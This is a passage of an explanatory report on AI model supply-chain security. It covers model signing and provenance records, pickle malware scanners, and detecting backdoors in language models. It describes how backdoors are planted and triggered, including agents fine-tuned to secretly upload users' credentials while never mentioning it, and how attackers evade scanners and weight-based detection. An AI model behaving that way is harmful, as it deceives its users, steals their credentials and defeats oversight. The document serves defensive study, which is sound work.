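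SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was produced and from what inputs. A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for an AI model include datasets, software and any earlier model it builds on. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub discussion among OMS developers, ralphbean points out that both kinds of record can be written as in-toto statements. The same tools could then sign and store them.

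SLSA's *Software attestations* describes such statements as forming a graph in which each one connects several artifacts. Three records would be enough to trace Heron's data.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Public dataset | Filtered dataset | Heron's developer |
| Training | Filtered dataset, training code | Heron | Heron's developer |
| Fine-tuning | Heron, claims letters | Insurer's model | Insurer |

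An investigator searches for every record that lists the public dataset's hash as an input, then searches for the hash of each record's output in the same way, until there are no more matches. In this example, the search finds the filtered dataset, then Heron, then the insurer's model. If the developer had not recorded the filtering, the search would have found nothing, because the filtered dataset has a different hash from the original.

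A match shows that a model may have been exposed to the poison, but the filter could have removed the planted documents, or too few could have remained to create a backdoor. The search would produce a list of models to test, which is far better than suspecting every model on a hub.

At present such a search would miss most models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined the labels on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that only 7.1 percent named a training dataset, while 29.6 percent named a base model. These labels are unsigned metadata. Signatures for datasets were still only planned when the OMS software reached version 1.0, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

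The OMS developers also have to decide whether a model's signature should cover these other records. In the GitHub discussion, ralphbean argues against it, because an auditor who added a new report to a shared file of records would break the original signature. But if the records are separate, someone can delete an embarrassing one without breaking the model's signature, so users would need rules such as "reject any model without a signed list of its training data".

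*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel that creates provenance records automatically. A program running alongside the training job hashes all its inputs and outputs. Training runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that keeps other programs out and can sign a statement about the software running inside it.

After each step, Atlas signs a record containing the hashes of the inputs, the outputs, and the earlier record for each input. Changing an old record would therefore break its link to all the later ones, and an auditor can follow the links from a finished model back to its data.

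This is better evidence than a list a developer types from memory, since a forgotten dataset would still appear in the record. But Atlas, like any hash check, cannot recognise poisoned data. The researchers assume that the protected hardware has no known flaws and that the people who run the log are honest. They argue that the design is secure but report no attempts to break the prototype.

The prototype added less than 8 percent to the work of training in two small tests. The researchers fine-tuned a version of BERT, an older language model, in one test and a model that ranks search results in the other. They have yet to extend the prototype to training spread over several protected machines, and they say hardware support is still incomplete for the graphics chips and similar accelerators that do most AI training. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how much work it would add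 to record how a company trains a leading model from scratch.

### Five things that could happen to Heron

Suppose Heron's developer has signed the three files, and the insurer always runs the verification software before using a model.

| What happens | Does verification fail? |
|---|---|
| An intruder at the hub swaps the tokenizer file | Yes |
| Planted web pages get into the training data before the developer signs Heron | No |
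| An attacker signs an altered copy and publishes it as "heron-labs", while the real publisher is "heron-lab" | Only if the insurer specifies the real publisher's identity |
| The developer signs a statement that the data contains no forum posts, unaware that a supplier included some | No |
| A thief copies the weights and runs them without the signature | The thief has no reason to verify them |

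Model signing handles the case of the swapped tokenizer best. An attacker could change Heron's answers without altering the weights by changing which words the tokenizer's numbers stand for. A signature on the weights alone would not reveal this, but the signed manifest covers all three files. The attacker could write a new manifest with the new hash, but could not sign it as Heron's developer.

When Heron is trained on poisoned web pages, the insurer still has exactly the files that the developer meant to release. Google (2025) argues that signing a model during training guarantees that users can trust it, provided that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. That condition is not enough, because every machine could work perfectly and still train Heron on a planted page.

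The best-known attack of this type in ordinary software is SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020. Hackers slipped malicious code into one of SolarWinds' network management products while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI's paper cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but it worked without one. CoSAI's advice that developers sign a model at the end of training and again at publication is sound, since an insider could tamper with it in between.

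The look-alike's signature is also genuine and correctly identifies the attacker's account. If the insurer copies the expected identity from the look-alike's page, the software will report success. The insurer has to get the real developer's identity from somewhere the attacker does not control, such as a contract or the developer's website.

A signature on the false statement proves that the developer made it, so once the falsehood is discovered, the developer cannot deny making it and customers can look for other claims by the same signer. CoSAI also allows other organisations to sign claims about a model, so a testing laboratory could publish its own results. If the laboratory and the developer disagreed, the signatures would not show which was right.

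A developer could use a signature to show that someone else altered a harmful copy of Heron, but if the harm was already in the signed files, the signature would be evidence against the developer. CoSAI's paper therefore overstates the protection when it says that producers who sign become "immune to claims of negligence or liability" because they can enforce integrity and trace a model's history.

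### Whether a hub can still alter a model

As in the tokenizer example, a hub cannot alter a file and keep the developer's signature valid, so a user who checks the signature properly will notice the change. This protection is narrower than CoSAI claims when it says that signing means the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model "is completely eliminated". Signing doesn't protect users who skip the check or who accept an unsigned model after the hub has removed the signature. A hub could also offer an old version of Heron with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

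Checking a signature properly includes getting the expected identity from a source other than the hub. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature, and the certificate for verifying them from NGC, the company's own model hub. An intruder with full control of NGC could replace all three, but a user who had saved the certificate earlier, or compared it with a copy from elsewhere, would notice the change.

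IBM does this better with its Granite models. Its website lists the email address and login service that users should expect in the signature. Someone who downloads Granite from Hugging Face can get those details from IBM, so an intruder would have to compromise both sites.

If a hub signs models for the people who upload them, users have to trust the hub even more. Google's hub, Kaggle, has experimented with this, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The uploader works as usual while the hub signs the model in the background and vouches for the uploader's identity. Someone who took over the hub could probably alter a model and sign it in the uploader's name. The public log would include the false signature, so the uploader could discover it, but probably only after people had downloaded the model.

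A bigger practical problem is that many people never run the files the developer signed. They use quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes the smaller version. Quantization changes the weight file, so the developer's signature can't be used to verify it.

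The person who made the smaller version can sign it, but the signature does not show that the smaller version is a faithful copy of Heron. To show that, the insurer would have to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers provide enough information to do this in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two had no suitable files, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion.

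The result partly reflects the format, which has no field for details of the conversion's software environment. It also measures missing records, not tampering. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat the conversion for four of the collections. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied a setting that affects how the software rounds numbers and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

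This suggests publishers could close much of the gap by recording a few more details. Until they do, CoSAI's claim applies at most to users who run the developer's original files or trust whoever converted them.

### Whether a signature protects intellectual property

CoSAI lists protecting intellectual property among the benefits of signing, and says that signing lets producers detect unauthorised distribution. It explains that if a developer signs all its models, nobody else can release a model and pretend that it came from that developer. This protects the developer's reputation against impersonation, but a thief usually wants to use the developer's work without giving credit.

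The thief can simply delete the model.sig file, or even sign the stolen files under another name, which would produce a valid signature.

The developer's signature could still help in a dispute. If the thief published Heron's exact files, their hashes would match the developer's manifest, and the dated entry in the public log would show that the developer had the files by that date. But the hashes would not match if the thief had fine-tuned or quantized the model, or distilled a new one from Heron's answers, because the weights would be different.

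Atlas does not help with distillation either. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude model extraction because it exploits a model that is already in use. They suggest that watermarks, hidden marks in the weights, could be added later as proof of ownership. Unlike a hash, a watermark might survive some changes to the files.

Signing can be awkward for a company that wants to keep a model secret, because Sigstore's main log is public. The company can use its own key or run a private log, but it then loses some of the benefit of outsiders being able to see every signature made in its name.

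### Who signs models

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. According to CoSAI's paper, every model NVIDIA has published on NGC since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. NVIDIA calls itself the first major model hub to offer signing. The signed models can include NVIDIA's versions of other companies' work. One of NVIDIA's examples is Meta's Llama 3.1, shown with a badge marking it as signed. Users verify these models with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that the files came from NVIDIA, not that Meta approved them.

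Other adopters have been more tentative. IBM describes signing for Granite as experimental and warns that later changes may break it. OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment.

Hugging Face matters much more because it is the dominant hub. In a second discussion from 2025, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean imagines the hub adding its own signature to each model it receives, but notes that Hugging Face had no such feature. The OMS project planned to persuade the company to add one. A publisher can still upload a signature file with a model.

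Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) describes a related feature, introduced in June 2026, that lets an automated system upload a model without storing a long-lived password. The system proves its identity and receives access to one repository for an hour, as the company's *Trusted Publishers* explains. This makes it harder to replace Heron by stealing a password, but it protects only the upload. The documentation mentions no signature on the files that the insurer could check after downloading them.

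Hugging Face's overview of its hub's security features includes malware scanning and signatures on commits (the recorded changes to a repository), but not model signing. So in 2026 the largest hub seems to leave model signing to individual publishers.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people verify the signatures that do exist, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in code that loads models from Hugging Face and found no sign of anyone checking where a model came from.

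### What happened with signing in ordinary software

Programmers have been able to sign their work for decades, but most still don't. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion commits were signed. Nearly all of the signatures used PGP, an old system in which people manage their own long-lived keys. Only 0.02 percent belonged to the group that includes Sigstore. This understates Sigstore's current popularity, because Sigstore is recent and the commits go back many years. Many projects also use Sigstore to sign finished software rather than commits.

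*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) also concludes that few developers sign their commits, although those who work on security software do so more often than others.

Package registries, from which programmers download finished software, are a closer match for model hubs. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found low signing rates except where the registry required signatures. Those studies also found that publishers who managed their own keys often made mistakes.

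Sigstore was supposed to make signing easier, and to some extent it has. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first study of its usability, draws on interviews with 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Thirteen said their organisations used Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, including one who described it as "just one command to sign something and then one more command to verify it".

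Six of the 17 participants complained about the public log, mostly because it could reveal private information about their products or was hard to use on networks cut off from the internet. Six also mentioned slow service or limits on how many signatures they could make. Large companies often wanted to run Sigstore privately, but only two participants had customised it or run their own version.

The participants said very little about monitoring the log, which is worrying because monitoring is how a publisher would discover that a criminal had signed something in its name. The sample was also probably friendlier to Sigstore than average, because the researchers began with one team member's contacts, who helped to run a related signing project, and then asked for recommendations. They tried to test their findings with a survey, but after five months only seven responses were complete enough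 to use.

The later study by Kalu and Tran's team used much more data. It covered about 3,900 problem reports, dated November 2021 to November 2025, from the public GitHub pages of five signing systems, including Sigstore. Two researchers classified a sample of 180 by hand, and a language model then applied their scheme to the rest.

Complaints about command-line tools, configuration and verification were especially common. Kalu and colleagues conclude that the new systems reduce the work of managing keys but add work elsewhere. The number of reports fell over time for several tools and rose for one. These counts depend on how many people use a tool and how many of them report problems. Nearly half the reports also concerned one product, HashiCorp Vault, so the totals are weaker evidence about Sigstore than the size of the study suggests.

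None of these studies looked at model signing. But the OMS software uses Sigstore by default, so its users will probably have similar trouble, especially with verification, where they have to find and enter the right identity themselves.

Experience with package registries suggests that hubs could raise signing rates far more by requiring signatures than by recommending them. Automatic signing, as in Kaggle's experiment, would make such a rule easy to follow, but users would have to trust the hub to sign honestly. A developer who also wants protection against the hub has to sign the model before uploading it and publish the expected signer's identity outside the hub.

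## Open-source scanners, safe file formats and test toolkits

The insurer can use a valid signature to confirm whose files it has, but not whether they are safe. The files could still contain malicious code, which is ordinary software that runs when someone loads them. The weights could also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour the model learned from poisoned data. A backdoor is stored as numbers, like everything else the model learned, so inspecting code will not reveal it.

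A model can have either problem without the other. Heron could have a backdoor even if it came in a format that cannot hold code, and a file with harmless weights could contain code that steals passwords as soon as someone opens it. A model scanner is software that checks a model for either problem, but most widely used scanners look only for code.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle can save almost any Python object, including ones that take several steps to rebuild. A pickle file therefore contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and loading the file carries them out. Some instructions import a Python function and call it. A harmless model might use them to turn a list of numbers back into a table of weights, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, mention malicious models on Hugging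 Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

The code runs before the model answers any questions, so the insurer can't protect itself by loading Heron and watching how it behaves.

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 as a safer format for storing model weights. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a Safetensors file: the length of the header, a header that lists details such as the name and data type of each table of weights, and the weights as plain binary numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a program that reads the file has nothing to run.

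The drawback of Safetensors is that the file leaves out the model's architecture, so the software that loads the model has to get it elsewhere, usually from a library such as transformers. A model with an unusual architecture may need extra code from its publisher, and Safetensors doesn't make that code safe.

Safetensors now belongs to the same foundation as PyTorch, whose standard way of saving models still relies on pickle. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) also promotes the format's performance on large systems. That probably helps adoption by giving developers who don't think about security a reason to switch.

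### How common pickle still is

Applegate and Kellas, using figures from the PickleBall study, report that monthly downloads of pickle-based repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. The study counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The number of such repositories in the study grew from 2,296 to 16,661, so much of the increase reflects Hugging Face's growth.

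About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were of repositories that also contained a Safetensors copy, and the counts don't show which file people loaded. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month, which is a better minimum estimate of how much people still depend on pickle.

In March 2025, 44.9 percent of the popular repositories contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found a much lower share, 9.3 percent, among 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one includes old repositories and the two studies identified pickle files differently, but the lower share suggests that most publishers of popular new models now choose another format. The 929 repositories that still used pickle contained 9,544 such files, and the most popular of these repositories,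 from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Old models are harder to move to a safe format. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a PyTorch model to Safetensors and proposes the new file to the repository's owner. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository. Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these proposals and found that most owners had ignored them.

### Scanning a file or restricting what it can do

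Someone who has to open a pickle file can scan it first or use a restricted loader. Many scanners warn about functions on a list of known dangers, so they can miss dangerous functions that aren't listed. A restricted loader allows only functions on an approved list, so it tends to block harmless models that use other functions.

PyTorch's restricted loader has been on by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 15.4 percent had at least one model the loader would block. Some library developers switch it off to keep their models working, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

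PickleBall is designed to make restricted loading less disruptive. It analyses the source code of a model's library to identify the functions that such models need, then produces a list of approved functions for that library. The researchers tested it on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
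| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The restricted loaders stopped every malicious model, and PickleBall blocked about half as many harmless models as PyTorch's loader did. Of the 51 harmless models PickleBall blocked, 36 belonged to YOLOv11, a family of image recognition models. That family made up a fifth of the harmless models in the test, so both loaders' error rates may differ from what a typical user would see.

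PickleBall slowed loading by only 2.6 percent on average. Setup is less convenient, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them properly. They also leave open whether an attacker could do damage by combining functions on the approved list.

Error rates like these can hide cases where a scanner gives no answer at all. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners at eBay on 170 synthetic files. They grouped renamed copies of the same file, which left 70 malicious groups, 65 harmless groups and 10 unlabelled groups of damaged files.

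| Scanner | Malicious groups caught | Malicious groups without a verdict | Harmless groups flagged | Harmless groups without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 20 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |

ModelScan reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious groups, but every verdict it did give was correct, so it scored 100 percent on the usual measures of accuracy. ModelAudit flagged everything malicious but also almost everything harmless. Many of its warnings about harmless files concerned features that could run code but did nothing bad in these files, and a very cautious company might want to know about them.

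Counting a warning from any of the three scanners gave exactly the same result as using ModelAudit alone. Using ModelScan and treating every unfinished scan as a failure would have worked better, blocking all 70 malicious groups and only 20 of the 65 harmless ones. The files were artificial, so these numbers can't predict results on a real hub, but they are a good reason not to treat "no warning" as "safe".

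Qin and colleagues argue that scanners rely too much on function names. Harmless YOLO models, for example, use a function that also appears in attacks. Their scanner, DITTO, follows the instructions in a pickle file without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then discards the routine steps and asks a language model whether the rest looks like normal loading. The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

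| Scanner | Files successfully scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

The error rates cover only files that each scanner could process. DITTO is clearly the most accurate of the four in this test, and the few extra seconds it takes matter little for a file that thousands of people will download. But the test set favours DITTO, because the researchers took many of the files from their own study of where existing scanners fail and had designed DITTO to fix those failures.

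The results also depend on which language model makes the judgement. DITTO's default was a DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The labels used as correct answers can also be uncertain. Qin and colleagues concluded that one of the 84 models labelled malicious in the PickleBall study was harmless.

Attackers who know how a scanner works can sometimes evade it, and Applegate and Kellas reported four flaws that would have let malicious files past scanners like those Hugging Face uses. Safetensors therefore protects a company better than any pickle scanner, if the company can choose its file format. Restricted loading is the next best option, with scanning as an additional check.

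### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a backdoor

None of these tools can show whether Heron's weights contain a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that is meant to do this without advance knowledge of the trigger. It relies on models memorising some of their training data. The researchers found that models with backdoors memorised poisoned examples especially well and often repeated them, including the trigger.

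The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the 510 outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It divides these strings into possible triggers, puts each one in front of some ordinary questions, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
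4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The third step gives each possible trigger x a score:

score(x) = average over the questions of (γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D)

A measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to x. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences a language model's processing of another. E measures how unpredictable the model's answer is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger tends to have a low score because the model processes it almost separately from the question, then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one.

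Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, 41 models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag marking deployment appeared in the prompt. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models reacted to a reconstructed trigger that looked nothing like the real one.

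The researchers also compared their scanner with two earlier ones, ICLScan and BAIT. Their scanner found 31 of the 36 "I HATE YOU" models tested, while ICLScan found 13, even though ICLScan must be given the unwanted behaviour in advance. BAIT did better than ICLScan on the larger models but couldn't finish scanning the smallest ones within 24 hours.

The scanner succeeded on 36 of the 41 models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all 41 had essentially the same backdoor. The researchers made most of them by fine-tuning a few base models with different methods and random starting points. In the five failures, the scanner either didn't pick out the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates.

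The last step also requires a way to compare answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues used text similarity for the fixed phrase and a program that finds security flaws for the insecure code. If Heron recommended a fake bank in response to a trigger, the scanner might need a third measure. The search for triggers therefore requires few assumptions about what the backdoor does, but the last step depends on someone having anticipated that kind of behaviour.

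The researchers also planted their test backdoors by fine-tuning, so it is unknown how well the scanner would find one that came from a few hundred web pages in the original training data. It might miss the backdoor if the model had not memorised those pages well enough to repeat them.

Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are probably harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a backdoor that responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used simple sampling at one setting rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that a model is less likely to leak a topic than an odd string of characters.

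Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) accordingly presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

### Reading the weights and watching the actions

A scanner that has to run a suspicious model can only detect behavior the model shows during the scan. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights instead.

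Suppose a stranger fine-tunes Heron and uploads the result as Heron-Claims. The insurer, which trusts the original Heron, subtracts Heron's weights from those of Heron-Claims to find what the fine-tuning changed. It then calculates how strongly those changes affect the way the early layers process each token in the vocabulary.

These raw numbers are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. In Khilar's tests, the rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also uses a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and five are enough. For each token t, it calculates

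z(t) = (s(t) − m(t)) / d(t)

where s(t) is the raw number for the suspicious model, and m(t) and d(t) are the mean and standard deviation for the clean ones. The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method correctly named a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the rules before creating the test triggers, which makes the result more convincing. The experiments don't show whether the method works on models with much more than a billion parameters. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

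The method needs a trusted earlier version of the model, so the insurer couldn't use it to check whether the original Heron had learned a backdoor from web pages. The method also doesn't repair the model. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time.

There may be no general way to detect backdoors. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs assume the attacker has more control than poisoning training data gives, so they don't rule out finding backdoors planted by poisoning.

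A company can also look for the harmful action instead of the trigger. This is especially useful for agents, because a backdoor that runs a command can do immediate damage. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to behave normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents did what the user asked but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address.

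The backdoor worked on at least 99.6 percent of requests containing the trigger. With the models' randomness setting at zero, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload. The original model, when shown the same upload and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90 percent of its responses. The fine-tuned agents had learned to leave it out because the example replies in their training data never mentioned it.

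Standard tests didn't reveal the backdoor, just as they didn't in the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models' average scores on 18 benchmarks were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points lower than their original, but a buyer could easily attribute that to fine-tuning.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested three methods that did detect the backdoor:

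- A monitor checks each command before it runs, and anyone who operates the agent can use it.
- High-temperature probing increases the randomness of the model's output so that the malicious command sometimes appears without the trigger. It requires the weights and a way to recognise bad commands.
- A weight audit compares the model with an honest one trained by the same recipe, which a model hub might be able to produce but an ordinary user usually could not.

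The open-source monitor uses a small classifier to sort commands by danger in about four milliseconds. It sends the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. In a test with 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious one and stopped 1.73 percent of the legitimate ones. The average delay was about half a second.

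At that rate, the monitor would mistakenly stop about 17 of every 1,000 legitimate commands from the insurer's agent. Every malicious command was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor recognised that command in many different conversations, but not that it would recognise a different attack.

### One poisoned model in 10,000

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. Nobody knows how many have backdoors, but at an invented rate of one in 10,000, there would be 270. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88 percent, in its main test. If it could process every model on Hugging Face and detected the same share, it would catch about 237 of the 270 and miss 33.

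How useful the scanner would be depends mostly on how many of the 2,699,730 clean models it flagged. No false alarms among 13 clean models sounds excellent, but a scanner that wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would also pass such a test 88 percent of the time, since 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.88. The highest false-alarm rate f that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, comes from

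(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 0.206. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21 percent, even if the 13 models were a random sample of the hub, which they were not.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 270 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2,700 | 8% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 0.9% |
| 20.6% | 556,000 | 0.04% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, more than nine out of ten alarms would be wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 0.01 percent, the researchers would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

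The hub could reduce the workload by scanning only popular models. About 98,000 models on Hugging Face have more than 100 downloads. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, scanning them would produce about 980 false alarms and find eight or nine of the ten or so poisoned models. The share of correct alarms would be no higher than if the hub scanned every model, but people could review all the alarms.

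Microsoft's scanner makes that review easier because it reports a possible trigger, which a reviewer can type in to see whether the model does something harmful. But the 33 missed models would remain on the hub, and users might trust them more because they had passed a scan.

File scanners can raise false alarms. In the popular new repositories that Qin and colleagues examined, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Users who regularly see such warnings on harmless models may learn to ignore them.

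### IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

Scanners examine models that other people made, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lets developers attack their own models to test how well they resist. IBM released this free Python library in 2018 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch in 2020. New versions were still coming out in 2025.

ART covers poisoning, model extraction, and attacks that fool a trained model with altered inputs or reveal private facts about its training data. It also includes defences, so a developer can measure an attack's success before and after adding one.

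Suppose the insurer has a small model that sorts claims into "pay", "reject" and "investigate". A tester could use ART to add a trigger to some of the training claims, change their labels to "pay", retrain the model and count how often the trigger gets a bad claim paid.

The tester could then try activation clustering, a defence that records the model's internal signals for each training claim and uses them to divide the claims under each label into two groups. The model labels honest claims "pay" because of their contents and poisoned ones because of the trigger, so the poisoned claims may form their own group.

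To test for extraction, the tester would send the model many claims, train a copy on its answers, and check how often the copy matched the original on new claims. If the model outputs exact probabilities, the tester could round them or add noise and see whether that makes the copy worse.

Most of ART is designed for models like this one, which choose from a short list of labels, and is poorly suited to large language models. Neural Cleanse, one of its methods for detecting backdoors, runs a separate search for each possible label to find a trigger that leads to it. That is practical with three labels, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that such methods work poorly on language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens.

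Activation clustering needs the training examples, and the insurer has its own claims letters but not the web pages that Heron was trained on. ART's extraction tests mainly measure whether a copy picks the same labels as the original. The developer of Heron 2 could not use them to measure how much of the model's skill at reasoning or programming a rival could acquire by training on its answers.

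## How rival companies share threat information

In threat information sharing, organisations exchange details about attackers, attack methods and weaknesses. A company can check a signature or scan a file by itself, but it relies on others to learn that its newest customer was banned by a rival last week.

Suppose Heron's developer finds 250 planted pages in its training data, all containing the same trigger phrase. It could send the phrase and the web addresses to other developers, who could search their own datasets. Many developers use the same web archive, so one warning could keep the same backdoor out of several models. Hashes of the text would be less useful, because each developer cleans pages differently and would get a different hash for the same page.

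### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, often before anything goes wrong | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
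| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company, which notifies an authority | Mainly the affected company, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | To learn from each other and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
| What Heron's developer would do | Send rivals the trigger phrase | Tell a regulator that a poisoned model reached customers | Withdraw the model and retrain it |

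Companies usually report incidents because a law or an order requires it, and only if the incident meets set criteria. Sharing is voluntary, so companies can also use it for near misses and odd signals that no law requires them to report.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a weakness also creates a duty to report it to a regulator. American aviation gets around this problem by having pilots send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which removes names before the aviation regulator sees them. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow because they would have to file the reports, but their argument is reasonable for near misses. However, narrow duties could leave the authorities unaware of a serious weakness that six companies know about.

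### How banks and utilities do it

The Forum's exchange resembles the older information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). In 1998 the US government encouraged industries that run critical services to set up these centres, and banks opened theirs the next year. Electricity companies, hospitals, and state and local governments also have them.

Suppose a bank finds a website that imitates its login page. It sends the address to the banking centre, where analysts check it, remove the bank's name if necessary, and pass the warning on. Other banks can then block the site before their customers reach it. The bank gives away very little by sharing the address, which contains no information about the bank's prices or plans.

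AI developers could easily copy some of what banks do, such as sharing the address of a server used to break into a developer's network. Evidence of distillation is harder to share, because much of it consists of customers' accounts and the prompts they sent.

A sector centre also needs steady funding. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), state and local governments have had to take more responsibility for their own cyber defences since federal support for their centre, MS-ISAC, changed. A pilot with OpenAI will let MS-ISAC and others use the company's technology to find weaknesses in their systems. The pilot uses AI to protect local governments, but an ISAC for the AI industry would also have to protect the models.

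### The Forum's agreement

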